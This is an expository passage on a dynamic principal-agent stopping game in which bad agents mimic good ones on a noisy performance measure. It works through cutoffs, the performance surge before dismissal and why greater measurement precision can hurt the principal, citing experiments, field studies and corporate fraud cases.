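Just below the cutoff, the option's value rises by g percent when the odds rise by 1 percent. Just above the cutoff, the option is worth what she would get by committing to exercise it at the next chance, plus a premium for being free to change her mind. This premium falls by h percent when the odds rise by 1 percent.

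With an honest measure, g = ½(√(1 + 8r2/ψ²) + 1) and h = ½(√(1 + 8(r2 + λ)/ψ²) − 1). In the example, g is 1.33 and h is 1.07, which makes the square bracket 2.07. The principal therefore stops once the odds that the agent is bad reach 2.07 to 1, so the honest-signal cutoff is p = 0.674.

When a bad agent mimics, the same formula holds, but g and h are larger. The principal's belief moves slowly near the cutoff and may take a long time to reach it from just below, so her option loses value quickly with distance from the cutoff. If the two discount rates are equal, as in the example, g and h follow from the last table. Each column gives one of them as the absolute value of 1/(t(t − x)), where t = (1 − a)/s. The results are g = 2.95 and h = 3.21, which lower the bracket to 1.29 and the cutoff to 0.563. If the discount rates differ, a computer has to solve the equation for W numerically, trying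 different cutoffs until W meets R at the cutoff without a kink.

The example has four stopping beliefs. A principal who could stop at any instant and observed an unmanipulated measure would wait until p reached 0.8, by the formula for the firing problem in the first section. If she can stop only at random times, she loses more by passing up a chance, so the cutoff drops to 0.674. Mimicking lowers it to 0.563, and if she expected to learn nothing more, she would stop at 0.5.

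Mimicking by bad agents also lowers the value of her position, for example from about 0.20 to about 0.08 at even odds. She still never stops below the break-even belief, because even a heavily manipulated measure is worth something to her as long as a stays below 1.

### Moving the cutoff

The formula multiplies the break-even odds by a number that depends on neither w_NI nor w_I, so a solution is easy to adapt to different stakes. In the venture example, raising the payoff from a successful startup from 4 to 10 raised the break-even belief from 0.5 to 0.8, or from even odds to 4 to 1. The investor should then stop when the odds reach 1.29 × 4, a belief of about 0.84. A bad founder would start to mimic at a belief of about 0.49 instead of 0.19, and his peak intensity would still be 0.83.

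The same property explains why there is only one equilibrium cutoff. Suppose the agent expected the principal to wait until 0.674, as she would with an honest measure. He would shift his mimicking up to match, so that it started at about 0.28, peaked at 0.674 and ended at about 0.73. The measure would then be least informative just below 0.674, so she would do better to stop earlier. He would anticipate that too, and the cutoff he expects matches the one that is best for her only at 0.563.

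Ekmekci and colleagues prove that such a point exists by comparing the cutoff the agent expects with the principal's best reply. Her best reply is above the expected cutoff when that cutoff is very low, since she never stops below p\*\*, and below it when it is very high. The best reply varies continuously with the expected cutoff, so the two must be equal somewhere in between. There is only one such point because translation invariance fixes the ratio of the cutoff odds to the break-even odds.

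### How much depends on the cost of mimicking

The procedure assumes that the principal and the agent both know all eight numbers. In practice, c may be the hardest to estimate, since a bad agent has an incentive to hide what his manipulation costs him. The following table shows the results of repeating the calculation with different values of c and everything else unchanged.

| Cost of full mimicking, c | Threshold r\* | Peak intensity | Cutoff p\* |
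|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.27 | 0.997 | 0.502 |
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0.631 |

If full mimicking costs the agent half as much as in the example, the measure becomes almost useless to the principal at the moment of decision, and she should stop almost as soon as she thinks the agent more likely bad than good. If it costs twice as much, her cutoff moves more than halfway from 0.563 to the honest-signal cutoff of 0.674. The table understates what a fine on manipulation could do, because it holds u fixed. A higher c therefore also raises u + c, which the agent earns when he doesn't mimic, so he has more to lose from dismissal and more reason to mimic. A fine that doubled the cost from 1 to 2 would instead leave u + c at 2 and lower u from 1 to 0. The threshold r\* would then be about 0.53 rather than 1.02, and the agent in the example, whose discount rate is 0.5, would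 hardly mimic.

A founder who pays for inflated figures with his company's money, as the SEC alleges IRL's founder did, probably belongs near the top row or above it. An investor who uses the middle row for such a founder will wait too long. She will also read too much into the reports while she waits, because she expects less mimicking than there is. The model doesn't cover this second mistake, since its principal always expects the right amount of mimicking.

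### What the uniqueness result leaves open

Ekmekci and colleagues build smoothness into their definition of a Markov equilibrium. The agent's intensity can't jump from one belief to the next, and neither player's value can have a kink. They state that they don't look for equilibria without these properties and that their theorem doesn't rule them out. For example, they don't consider a bad agent who switches abruptly from no mimicking to heavy mimicking at some belief.

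The restriction to strategies that depend only on the current belief also matters. Ekmekci and colleagues check that neither player could do better against the other's equilibrium strategy by using any other strategy, including one that also depends on how long the relationship has lasted or how the belief reached its current level. But there might be other equilibria in which both players use such strategies, each because the other does.

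A more practical problem is that when a good agent can choose his own drift at no cost, there is a second equilibrium in which both types have zero drift. The procedure still gives the principal a consistent prediction, but another prediction is also consistent. She needs some reason to believe that good agents in her case perform well, such as their record in earlier relationships.

In Cetemen and Margaria's model, both types of agent, including the good one, choose costly actions. Finding an equilibrium therefore requires solving two linked equations, one for each type's value, whereas the stopping game needs only one. They prove that an equilibrium exists and give conditions under which, in every equilibrium, both types push the measure further than serves their immediate interests. Under those conditions, a principal can predict which way the measure will be distorted, but to set a cutoff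 she would have to solve the equations for her own case.

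## Reading the performance record before a termination

Once the principal has set her cutoff, she still has to interpret the reports that arrive as her belief approaches it. Ekmekci and colleagues show that the performance she should expect from the agent often improves just before she gives up on him, rather than getting steadily worse as she grows more suspicious.

### What to expect at each belief

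Expected performance is the average drift of the measure from the point of view of someone who knows the principal's belief but not the agent's type. The previous section gave the formula for it:

expected performance = μ(1 − p + pa)

A rise in p affects expected performance in two ways. It makes the agent less likely to be good, which lowers expected performance at any fixed a below 1. Ekmekci and colleagues call this the belief effect. Below the cutoff, however, a bad agent mimics more as p rises, and this manipulation effect raises expected performance. If the agent is too impatient to mimic, only the belief effect remains, and expected performance falls linearly as μ(1 − p).

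The table below separates the two parts for the example from the previous sections. All entries except p are fractions of μ, recalculated from the equations of Ekmekci and colleagues.

| Belief p | Contributed by good agents, 1 − p | Added by mimicking, pa | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.193 (mimicking starts) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| 0.35 (lowest point) | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.76 |
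| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 0.563 (cutoff) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 0.632 (mimicking ends) | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |

Expected performance keeps falling for a while after bad agents start to mimic, because at first they mimic too little to offset the growing chance that the agent is bad. It falls to about 0.76μ near p = 0.35, then climbs to about 0.91μ at the cutoff, a level the principal last expected when she thought the agent only 9 percent likely to be bad. If bad agents didn't mimic, she would expect 0.44μ at the cutoff. Above the cutoff, bad agents mimic less as p rises. This and the growing chance that the agent is bad both lower expected performance, which drops by more than half before p reaches 0.632.

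### When performance rises before the cutoff

Theorem 2 of Ekmekci and colleagues gives conditions for this pattern, in which expected performance falls until p reaches some belief below the cutoff, rises to a local peak exactly at p\*, and then falls again. The theorem holds everything fixed except the agent's discount rate r1 and the rate λ at which the principal gets chances to stop. If λ is above some level λ̄, the pattern appears whenever the agent is patient enough to mimic at all (r1 below r\*).

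The condition on λ matters because an agent who expects a long wait before dismissal has less reason to protect his reputation. If the principal in the example got a chance to stop only once every four units of time on average (λ = 0.25), the threshold r\* would be about 0.40. An agent with a discount rate just below that would mimic near the cutoff, but too little to keep expected performance from falling throughout. Ekmekci and colleagues show that when λ is small, expected performance either falls throughout or has the shape in the table. At any λ, it has that shape if the agent is patient enough.

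You can check a particular case without knowing λ̄. Let v be the bad agent's value at the current belief. While he is mimicking below the cutoff, his intensity rises with the log-odds at the rate

slope of a = 1 − a − 2(v − u)/c

The manipulation effect is p times this slope. The belief effect is −(1 − a)p(1 − p), because p rises by p(1 − p) for each unit of log-odds. Adding the two shows that expected performance rises exactly when

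(1 − a)p > 2(v − u)/c

The left side is the gap between expected performance and μ, as a fraction of μ. The right side measures how much more the agent's position is worth than u, his payoff from mimicking fully forever without being dismissed. His position loses value as the principal grows more suspicious, so the right side keeps shrinking. Therefore, once expected performance starts to rise, it continues to rise until the cutoff.

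If the agent's value at the cutoff, v\*, is below u, the right side is negative at that point and the rise is certain. In the example, v\* is 0.632 and u is 1, so the condition holds. The theorem's proof uses a λ̄ of at least 4.5 for these values, but the pattern already appears at λ = 2.

### What a late surge tells the principal

The principal should not treat strong late performance as a sign that the agent is bad. Since a bad agent never mimics fully, a good one outperforms him on average at every belief. At the cutoff, where the agent is still good with probability 0.44, a good agent's drift is μ and a bad one's is about 0.83μ. A better report is therefore always better news about the agent, however close she is to dropping him. If she punished strong quarters, a good agent would be more likely than a bad one to be dropped.

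In other games, it can be rational to distrust excellent results. In Espinosa and Ray's *Noisy Agents*, agents can pay to add noise to their signal or remove it, and the principal keeps an agent whose signal is moderate but replaces one whose signal is very bad or very good. In the stopping game, the agent can raise his average performance but can't change the noise, so an excellent result gives the principal no reason for suspicion.

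Near the cutoff, performance has to be higher to reduce the principal's suspicion. By the updating formula in the first section, suspicion falls only if performance exceeds ½(1 + a)μ, which is 0.5μ before bad agents start to mimic and about 0.92μ at the cutoff. A report of 0.8μ therefore lowers suspicion early in the relationship but raises it slightly at the cutoff.

Reports near the cutoff also carry only about a sixth of the weight they had before any mimicking, so a late surge doesn't make up for an early shortfall of the same size. Two agents with the same total can have very different reputations, depending on when they delivered it. A principal who looks only at totals, or only at recent growth, misses this information.

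The investor is also unlikely to recognize the surge in a single record. In the subscriber example from the second section, the rise from the lowest point to the peak is about 440 subscribers a month, less than a quarter of the ordinary monthly noise. She would need about 165 months of reports at each of the two beliefs where the low and the peak occur before the difference was twice its standard error, and she could only collect that much data from many startups.

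To check the theorem, the principal also has to sort those reports by the belief she held when each stretch of performance began, because the theorem describes what she should expect at each belief before she sees the next report. Agents reach the cutoff by performing worse than she expects. For p to climb from 0.50 to 0.563 in two units of time, for example, performance has to average about 0.65μ, although she expects between 0.82μ and 0.91μ at those beliefs. A faster climb requires even worse performance. An investor who averages the last few months of performance at startups she dropped may therefore find no surge, even if the theorem holds.

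The peak also passes quickly. Expected performance is highest when the principal's belief reaches the cutoff at which she becomes willing to stop, and it falls whichever way her belief moves next. If her belief falls back to 0.50, a bad agent relaxes and expected performance drops to 0.82μ. If her belief rises to 0.60, he starts to give up and expected performance drops to 0.59μ. Since the principal has to wait for a chance to stop, on average half a unit of time in the example, the last reports before a dismissal may already come from an agent who has stopped trying.

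With enough agents, an investor can use the same equation to estimate how much bad agents mimic. Rearranged, it gives

a = 1 − (1 − average performance/μ)/p

If startups she thinks are equally likely to be good or bad deliver 0.82μ on average, the bad ones must be mimicking at an intensity of about 0.64. If the average is 0.95μ, the intensity is 0.9, and imitation is probably easier for the bad ones than she assumed when she set her cutoff. These estimates depend on her beliefs, however, because if fewer of the startups are bad than she thinks, the extra good ones will raise the average without any additional mimicking.

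### Luckin Coffee, Theranos and WeWork

Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain some well-known corporate failures, in which suspicion grew while the company kept reporting strong results. According to their account, Luckin Coffee reported selling 470.1 percent more items in the third quarter of 2019 than in the same quarter of 2018. Its share price fell by 75 percent in April 2020, after suspicion and then an admission that sales data had been fabricated. Theranos claimed annual revenues of $100 million in 2014, when the actual figure was $100,000. WeWork, an office-sharing company, had expanded to more than 86 cities in 32 countries despite doubts about its profitability. It delayed its stock market listing in September 2019 and then lost 90 percent of its valuation.

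Ekmekci and colleagues claim only that their prediction "seems consistent with" these cases, and the cases can't support much more than that. They are well known because the companies collapsed. To learn whether a surge tends to come before a collapse, we would also need to count the companies that surged under suspicion and turned out to be sound. Theorem 2 also predicts a dip followed by a rise, and a single annual revenue figure, like the one for Theranos, can't show either.

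The cases also differ from the model in how the manipulation worked. A bad agent in the model can at most match a good one, but a company that invents its sales can report more than any viable competitor would achieve. WeWork's new offices were real, and it isn't clear that opening them was manipulation. In the stopping game the agent never admits to manipulation, but Luckin's share price fell after an admission, which gave investors far more information than another quarter of sales figures could have.

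### Do people manipulate noisy signals as the theory predicts?

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter assigns the types and sees what each participant does. Jeitschko and Normann (2011), in *Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings*, had 160 participants at the University of Bonn play a hiring game for 40 periods. Each period, a worker of high or low type chose an effort level between 25 and 65. High types preferred 50 and low types preferred 40, and any other choice reduced their payoff by half the square of the difference. A personnel manager then saw a signal of the effort and decided whether to employ the worker. The worker earned 100 points if employed, and the manager earned 100 for employing a high type or turning away a low type.

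In half of the sessions, the manager saw the effort exactly. In the other half, the computer added a random error with a standard deviation of 5. Jeitschko and Normann also set the chance that a worker was the high type at either one third or two thirds, and announced it to everyone. The low type is the bad agent in the stopping game, so p was two thirds or one third, respectively. The table gives the average effort of low types in the last 20 periods, after most learning had happened.

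| Chance of a high type | Signal | Predicted effort of low types | Actual effort of low types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Exact | 40.0 | 44.3 |
| 1/3 | Noisy | 42.5 | 45.2 |
| 2/3 | Exact | 50.0 | 46.9 |
| 2/3 | Noisy | 48.0 | 45.7 |

The low types' partial imitation is the best support for the theory. When the signal was noisy, 39 percent of their choices lay strictly between their own preferred effort and that of the high types, compared with 6 percent when the signal was exact. An intermediate effort makes little sense if the manager can see it, because the worker departs from their preferred effort and is still identified as a low type. With noise, it improves the worker's chance of being taken for a high type. The low types seem to have understood this trade-off, which also keeps the mimicking intensity between 0 and 1 in the stopping game.

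The evidence that people adjust their manipulation to their reputation is much weaker. With a noisy signal, low types should have chosen 5.5 units more effort when high types were common than when they were rare, but they chose only half a unit more. The four averages in the table are in the predicted order, and a test of that order is statistically significant, but the comparisons between individual pairs of treatments are not. Each treatment had only four independent groups of participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the observed response was less than a tenth of the predicted size, and the mimicking curve in the stopping game depends entirely on the agent's response to his reputation.

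When high types were rare and the signal was noisy, low types also spent too much. Given how managers actually behaved, their best choice was 42.0, and they exceeded it by 3.2 on average. Jeitschko and Normann suggest that participants may enjoy getting the job for its own sake. They also point out that choosing the wrong effort never cost either type more than 5.6 percent of expected earnings in any treatment, so participants had little reason to correct themselves. A principal who relies on the theory should allow for bad agents who keep manipulating when it no longer pays.

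The managers did rather well. They correctly reacted less sharply to differences in effort when the signal was noisy, and their hiring thresholds under noise were within about 1.2 units of the best ones given the workers' behavior. But unlike investors, they learned the worker's type and actual effort after every period, and they played the worker's role for half of the experiment. Investors rarely find out whether a startup they dropped would have succeeded, so they have fewer chances to learn how much to discount.

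*Noisy signaling* (De Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) reports experiments with several levels of noise. When noise is moderate or high, the model allows both a separating equilibrium, in which high types spend enough on the signal to set themselves apart, and a pooling equilibrium, in which both types behave alike. As noise increased, high types had to spend more to separate, and participants did so. As noise increased further, they tended to shift from separating to pooling.

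The results of de Haan and colleagues suggest that the second equilibrium mentioned in the previous section, in which both types perform equally badly and the principal ignores the measure, can occur in practice. A principal with a very noisy measure should take it seriously. When there was little noise and the prior was unfavorable, participants also kept separating even though separation was not an equilibrium. De Haan and colleagues can explain this with a simple model in which people learn from experience and imitate others.

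Neither experiment tests whether manipulation peaks at the cutoff. In each round, the worker faces one hiring decision and then meets someone new, so his reputation has no time to move towards a cutoff or recover from it. The manager also never has to choose between acting now and waiting for more evidence.

### Evidence from schools, workplaces and tax authorities

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly studied whether people respond to evaluation and the threat of dismissal, and less often when they respond. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) reviews much of this work. The clearest case of manipulation comes from Jacob and Levitt's 2003 study of standardized school tests, which found that holding schools accountable for the results led to manipulation of them. The study supports the premise that people tamper with a measure when something they care about depends on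 it, but it doesn't show whether they tamper more as they get closer to losing their jobs.

Dinerstein and Opper's 2022 study of teacher tenure comes closer to the principal's problem, since tenure is a decision about whether to keep someone. When schools gave a performance measure more weight in that decision, teachers redirected effort towards the measure, and the change affected which teachers the schools kept. An agent's effort in the stopping game also depends on how the principal uses the measure. But some of a teacher's extra effort on the measure may also improve her teaching, whereas the principal in the stopping game gets nothing from the extra performance. Her losses from manipulation are therefore probably larger than a school's.

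Two other studies in the review concern absence from work. Jacob found in 2013 that probationary teachers were absent less when they became easier to dismiss. Ichino and Riphahn found in 2005 that employees of an Italian bank were absent more once they gained protection against dismissal. In the stopping game, a bad agent with a good reputation slackens in much the same way. However, the studies compare people who can be dismissed easily with people who can't, while the game predicts how effort varies with reputation among people under the same rules. It predicts that those with the very worst reputations will also stop trying.

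In the stopping game, a bad agent never resigns, because even full mimicking leaves him better off than he would be elsewhere. But Dee and Wyckoff (2015) found that a credible threat of dismissal led more low-performing teachers to leave, while improving the later performance of those who stayed. Cai and colleagues (2025) found that closer monitoring of newly hired manufacturing workers raised performance but could also increase turnover. If some bad agents can find equally good work elsewhere, they may leave before they reach the cutoff. The principal would then see a smaller surge than the model predicts, and she would be rid of some bad agents without having to detect them.

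The field evidence closest to a peak at the cutoff comes from studies of fixed thresholds. In *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, Si and Zhou (2026) cite research on firms that bunch just below the size at which tax authorities audit them more strictly, and on households that rearrange their assets to qualify for Medicaid when they need long-term care. In their own model, an applicant gains most from extra effort when he is near the approval standard, for much the same reason that a bad agent mimics most at p\*.

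But bunching below an audit threshold shows only that firms will manipulate a measure around a published number, when they can see exactly how far they are from it. In the stopping game, the agent has to work out the cutoff, which is a belief in the principal's mind, from the reports and his understanding of her problem. If he misjudges it, he might surge too early or too late, and across many agents such mistakes would flatten the peak.

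*Dynamic Noisy Signaling* (Heinsalu, 2018) studies someone who sends a costly noisy signal while the reward for a good reputation first rises and then falls. The best plan is to raise effort slowly, peak before the reward does, and then cut back quickly. Heinsalu reports that advertising data follow this pattern. A bad agent in the stopping game also increases mimicking over a long range of beliefs and drops it over a short one, but for a different reason. Heinsalu's signaler responds to changes in the reward over time, and his effort peaks before the reward does because he prefers to spread it out. The agent in the stopping game responds to the principal's belief, which may reach the cutoff at any time or never.

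The alleged burst of advertisements before IRL's funding round, described in the second section, was also timed to a scheduled event. Managers who improve their figures before every annual review would produce a similar record, whatever their reputations. If dismissals tend to follow scheduled reviews, a surge before a dismissal can therefore have a simpler explanation than Theorem 2's.

None of these studies tests the peak at the cutoff. A direct test would need relationships long enough for reputations to change, a record of the principal's belief at each point, and independent evidence of each agent's type. Venture investors could supply evidence of type for startups they kept until a product launch, but not for the startups they dropped, which are the ones where the investors' belief passed the cutoff. A laboratory experiment could assign the types and let principals stop at random moments,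 as in the model.

Such an experiment would not have to be very large, because the experimenter knows which agents are bad and can leave the good ones out of the comparison. In the example, a bad agent's drift rises from about 0.31μ at p = 0.35 to 0.83μ at the cutoff, more than three times the rise in expected performance. About 13 units of observation time at each belief, instead of 165, would make the difference twice its standard error. If the experimenter also recorded each agent's choice of intensity, as Jeitschko and Normann recorded effort, noise in the performance measure would no longer affect the comparison.

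## Choosing how precise the measure is and how often to decide

So far the principal has taken the precision of her measure and the timing of her decisions as given, but she can often change both. An investor can ask for detailed daily figures instead of a rough monthly estimate, and a board can meet every month instead of every quarter. Both changes would help the principal if nobody manipulated the measure, but Ekmekci and colleagues show that either can leave her worse off when bad agents do.

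### Two effects of a clearer measure

How fast the principal learns depends on ψ(1 − a), where ψ is the signal-to-noise ratio and 1 − a is the share of the performance gap that remains after mimicking. Raising ψ directly speeds up learning, but it also makes her belief respond more strongly to performance. This gives a bad agent more reason to mimic, so a rises and 1 − a falls.

The table shows the running example solved again for several values of ψ. The last two columns give the value of the principal's position at even odds. That value would be 0 if she never learned anything and 0.4 if she learned the agent's type at once.

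| ψ | Peak intensity | ψ(1 − a) at the cutoff | Cutoff p\* | Value at even odds | Value if nobody mimicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.568 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.589 | 0.107 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.588 | 0.110 | 0.147 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 0.563 | 0.081 | 0.203 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.534 | 0.046 | 0.246 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.011 | 0.505 | 0.007 | 0.302 |

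Doubling ψ from 1.5 to 3 raises peak mimicking from about 0.83 to 0.996. The share of the gap left open at the cutoff shrinks to about a forty-fifth of its earlier size, so ψ(1 − a) falls from about 0.25 to 0.011 despite the higher ψ. The speed of learning depends on the square of ψ(1 − a), so evidence at the cutoff accumulates about 500 times more slowly. The principal loses more than nine-tenths of the value of her position. If the agent could not manipulate the measure, doubling ψ would have raised that value by about half.

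At even odds, the principal does best with ψ at about 0.9. In the subscriber example, she would prefer monthly figures with a standard deviation of about 3,300 to the actual 2,000. Up to a ψ of about 0.53, bad agents don't mimic at all, so more precision can only help her.

The best precision also depends on the principal's initial belief. It is about 1.2 if she starts at p = 0.2 instead of 0.5. A bad agent with a good reputation has little reason to mimic a good one yet, so a more precise measure can still detect him before he starts.

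### The threshold for frequent decisions

Theorem 3 of Ekmekci and colleagues describes what happens as ψ grows without limit and everything else stays the same. The outcome depends on whether the principal's chances to stop arrive faster or slower than

λ̃ = r1c/u

The threshold, λ = r1c/u, is where two payoffs from earlier sections are equal. A bad agent whom the principal has exposed expects r1(u + c)/(r1 + λ), and one who keeps the relationship forever by mimicking fully gets u.

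When λ is below λ̃, the agent is better off being exposed, because dismissal takes so long to arrive. He therefore never comes close to full mimicking, however precise the measure is. As ψ grows, the principal learns his type almost immediately. Her cutoff approaches 1, and her payoff approaches λ/(r2 + λ) × p × w_NI, which is what she would earn if she were told his type.

If λ is above λ̃, exposure is the worse outcome for a bad agent, who mimics almost fully to avoid it. The principal's cutoff then falls to the break-even belief p\*\*, and her payoff falls to what she would get without the measure. That payoff is zero when her belief is below p\*\*, and λ/(r2 + λ) times her expected payoff from stopping when her belief is above it.

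The theorem and the detailed proof use the ratio c/u, so the example's values give λ̃ = 0.5 × 1/1 = 0.5. The working paper prints 0.25 for the same values beside its plot of the theorem, and its outline of the proof inverts the ratio to u/c. The example's λ = 2 is well above both values of the threshold.

Further calculation shows that mimicking grows with λ in the example. If λ is below 1/6, a bad agent doesn't mimic at any ψ. At λ = 0.3 he may mimic, but always at less than half intensity. His intensity can approach 1 only if λ is above 0.5.

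A principal can apply the threshold more easily in another form. A very precise measure defeats itself when

c/(u + c) < λ/(r1 + λ)

The left side is the share of a bad agent's gains that full mimicking would use up. Suppose a board meets quarterly, so λ is about 4 per year, and the founder's discount rate is 0.2. A product launch is two years away on average, which adds 0.5 to his discount rate, so r1 is 0.7 and the right side is 0.85. A very precise measure would then be useless unless faking it used up more than 85 percent of the founder's gains from staying. Faking probably uses up a far smaller share when the founder inflates his figures at the company's expense.

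### What happens near the limit

Even when λ is above λ̃, the principal keeps learning as the measure becomes very precise, but what she learns doesn't change her decision.

If the principal's belief starts above p\*\*, it jumps almost at once, either to near certainty that the agent is bad or to just above p\*\*, where it practically stops moving. Stopping is at least as good as continuing at either belief. If her belief starts below p\*\*, she learns gradually, and more slowly the closer she gets to p\*\*, so her belief never crosses it. She continues with the agent, as she would have done without a measure.

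Below p\*\*, extra precision stops helping long before the measure becomes perfect. At p = 0.3 in the example, ψ(1 − a) is about 1.18 when ψ is 1.5 and 0.93 when ψ is 3, and it approaches about 0.92 as ψ grows without bound. At this belief, an investor with perfect accounting would learn more slowly than one with the original noisy figures.

The proof of Theorem 3 relies on what Ekmekci and colleagues call the Learning Lemma. The lemma applies to any range of beliefs that excludes 0 and 1, and to any level of mimicking short of full. As ψ grows, the time that the belief spends in this range while a bad agent mimics less than that level shrinks to zero. When ψ is large, the belief therefore leaves the range almost at once unless he mimics almost fully. This holds for any strategy that depends only on the current belief, whether or not it is an equilibrium strategy.

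Ekmekci and colleagues give the argument in their online appendix, for a closely related case. When the agent is bad, the principal's belief rises on average at the rate

ψ²(1 − a)² × p(1 − p)²

The belief can't rise by more than the width of the range before leaving it, so it can't stay there long when its average rate of increase is high. If the range is 0.3 to 0.5 and a bad agent mimics at half intensity or less, the belief rises at an average rate of at least 0.031ψ². It can rise by at most 0.2, so the expected time he can spend doing this is at most 6.4/ψ². That is about 0.7 units of time when ψ is 3 and 0.007 when ψ is 30.

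Ekmekci and colleagues compare the Learning Lemma with a result from "Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations" (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004). In that result, the amount of noise is fixed, and in the long run either observers learn the agent's type or his behavior converges to full mimicking. The lemma requires the noise to become very small, but it gives the same two alternatives without a long wait, which makes it more useful to a principal who discounts the future.

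With the lemma, the proof for λ above λ̃ takes three steps. Ekmekci and colleagues first show that a bad agent's payoff approaches u at every belief below the cutoff. The payoff can't stay above u, because either he mimics almost fully and earns about u, or his reputation falls almost at once to the cutoff, where he can't expect more than u. If the payoff stayed below u, he would have so much to gain from a better reputation that he would no longer be indifferent about mimicking more.

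They then show that a relationship that starts below the cutoff lasts a very long time. A bad agent earns about u per unit of time while the relationship continues and nothing afterwards, so his payoff can be close to u only if dismissal is so far off that discounting makes it negligible. A good agent is even less likely to reach the cutoff, so his relationship lasts too.

Suppose the principal's cutoff stayed some distance above p\*\*. At a belief between the two, the evidence she was waiting for would take almost forever to arrive, so waiting would be worth almost nothing. She would rather stop at her next chance, which would earn her a positive amount. The cutoff must therefore fall to p\*\*, and the value of waiting for information disappears.

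### Deciding less often

Corollary 1 of the theorem shows that, whenever λ is above λ̃, there are two levels of precision such that the principal prefers the lower one whatever her initial belief. Ekmekci and colleagues conclude that investors can sometimes do better with startups in volatile markets, and that rules requiring very precise disclosure may hurt the investors they are meant to protect. Corollary 2 shows that the principal can also be better off with fewer chances to stop if the measure is precise enough.

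The corollaries show that such cases exist, but not how precise the measure must be. The table below gives the value of the principal's position at even odds in the example for two levels of precision.

| Chances to stop per unit of time, λ | Average wait | Value at ψ = 1.5 | Value at ψ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.094 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.130 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.081 | 0.007 |

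When ψ is 3, a principal who gets a chance to stop every two units of time on average does about twenty times as well as one who gets a chance every half unit. Even when ψ is at its original 1.5, she would gain from having half as many chances. A longer wait hurts her once she has decided to stop, but it gives a bad agent less reason to mimic a good one, so she decides on better evidence.

The table also shows that the principal has to choose precision and timing together. Doubling ψ helps her when chances to stop are rare, but halves the value of her position at λ = 1. An investor who improves her reporting system and moves to monthly meetings at the same time may therefore be worse off, although each change looks like better oversight.

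Deciding less often helps only if the principal can't stop sooner. In the model, λ is given and both players know it. The board clauses quoted in the second section don't prevent an extra meeting when the figures look bad. A founder who expects one will mimic as if λ were high, even if few meetings are scheduled. Shares that are hard to sell, or a contract that releases money for a full year at a time, would be a more convincing constraint.

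### The same problem in a single decision

Si and Zhou find a similar problem, which they call the "pitfall of precision", in a model where a principal, such as a university or a bank, decides whether to approve an applicant. Unlike in the stopping game, the principal decides only once and the applicant cannot copy the good type exactly.

Each applicant has a quality θ that only he knows. The principal gains from approving applicants above some quality and loses from approving those below it. If she had no signal, she would reject everyone. An applicant chooses an effort e, which costs him e/θ, so better applicants pay less for the same effort. The effort has no value to her. She observes

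s = e + ε/ρ

where ε is random noise and ρ is the precision of the test, and she approves anyone whose signal exceeds a standard τ. Approval is worth 1 to every applicant.

Extra effort raises an applicant's chance of approval most when he is close to the standard, and hardly at all when he is well below it. Applicants above a certain quality therefore aim somewhat above the standard to protect themselves against bad luck, while the rest make no effort. In the equilibrium that Si and Zhou study, this cutoff is below the quality the principal wants, so some bad applicants try as well.

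A more precise test makes an applicant who didn't try less likely to pass by luck, and one who did try less likely to fail by bad luck. Si and Zhou call these the direct effects. The strategic effect is that effort becomes less risky, so applicants who would have given up decide to try.

When the test is rather noisy, the applicants it draws in are almost good enough, so approving them does the principal little harm. When the test is already very precise, nearly everyone who tries passes and nearly everyone else fails, so luck affects few results and the direct effects of more precision are close to zero. But each applicant newly drawn in is clearly bad, and goes from almost certain rejection to almost certain approval. Si and Zhou prove that beyond some level of precision, the loss from approving these applicants outweighs the direct gains.

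In the numerical example, quality θ is spread evenly between 5 and 15, and the principal gains θ − 11 from each approval. As the noise disappears, the dividing line is about 7.8 under the formula, so the principal approves 72 percent of applicants, and nearly half of those she approves are bad. Her expected payoff is about 0.28, compared with 0.8 if she could see each applicant's quality.

In Si and Zhou's model, a perfectly precise test is still worth something to the principal, since without it she would reject everyone and get zero. With the test, the worst applicants drop out because the effort required is too much for them. In the stopping game, however, a very precise measure can lose all its value, because a bad agent can match a good one exactly and the measure then can't distinguish them.

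Applicants themselves prefer more precision on average. So if two groups differ only in how precisely a test measures them, and both groups' tests are precise enough for the pitfall to apply, members of the group with the noisier test receive fewer approvals. But the principal would rather invite an application from that group, because fewer of its bad members try to pass. A low approval rate at one stage therefore doesn't show which group the institution favors overall.

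Si and Zhou suggest that the pitfall may help explain why universities have made standardized tests optional. They also cite research that attributes the change partly to social pressure. Their model shows that a university could gain from a noisier evaluation, but not that any university made tests optional for this reason.

### When manipulation does no harm

More precision can increase manipulation without hurting the principal. Si and Zhou show this with an example that has no approval decision. The agent's quality is normally distributed, and he wants the market's estimate of it to be as high as possible. He can push his signal above his true quality at a cost that rises with the square of the distortion.

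In this example, every agent inflates his signal by the same amount, whatever his quality. If quality has a variance of 1, that amount is 0.5 when ρ is 1 and 0.9 when ρ is 3. The market knows the amount and subtracts it, much as employers do in Holmström's career-concerns model. The pitfall doesn't arise here because the inflation leaves the differences between agents unchanged, and less noise makes them easier to see.

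Si and Zhou conclude that heavier manipulation isn't enough to cause the pitfall. In their approval model, the harm comes from applicants who switch from no effort to high effort, which an all-or-nothing decision encourages. They find the same pattern in simulations when the cost of effort rises more steeply, and when applicants can choose only between no effort and a fixed amount.

In the stopping game, mimicking changes gradually with reputation, but only bad agents do it. It therefore narrows the performance gap between good and bad agents, and the principal can't restore that gap by subtracting an expected amount from everyone's performance. Before making the measure more precise, she should check whether both types would inflate it equally, since she could then correct for the inflation.

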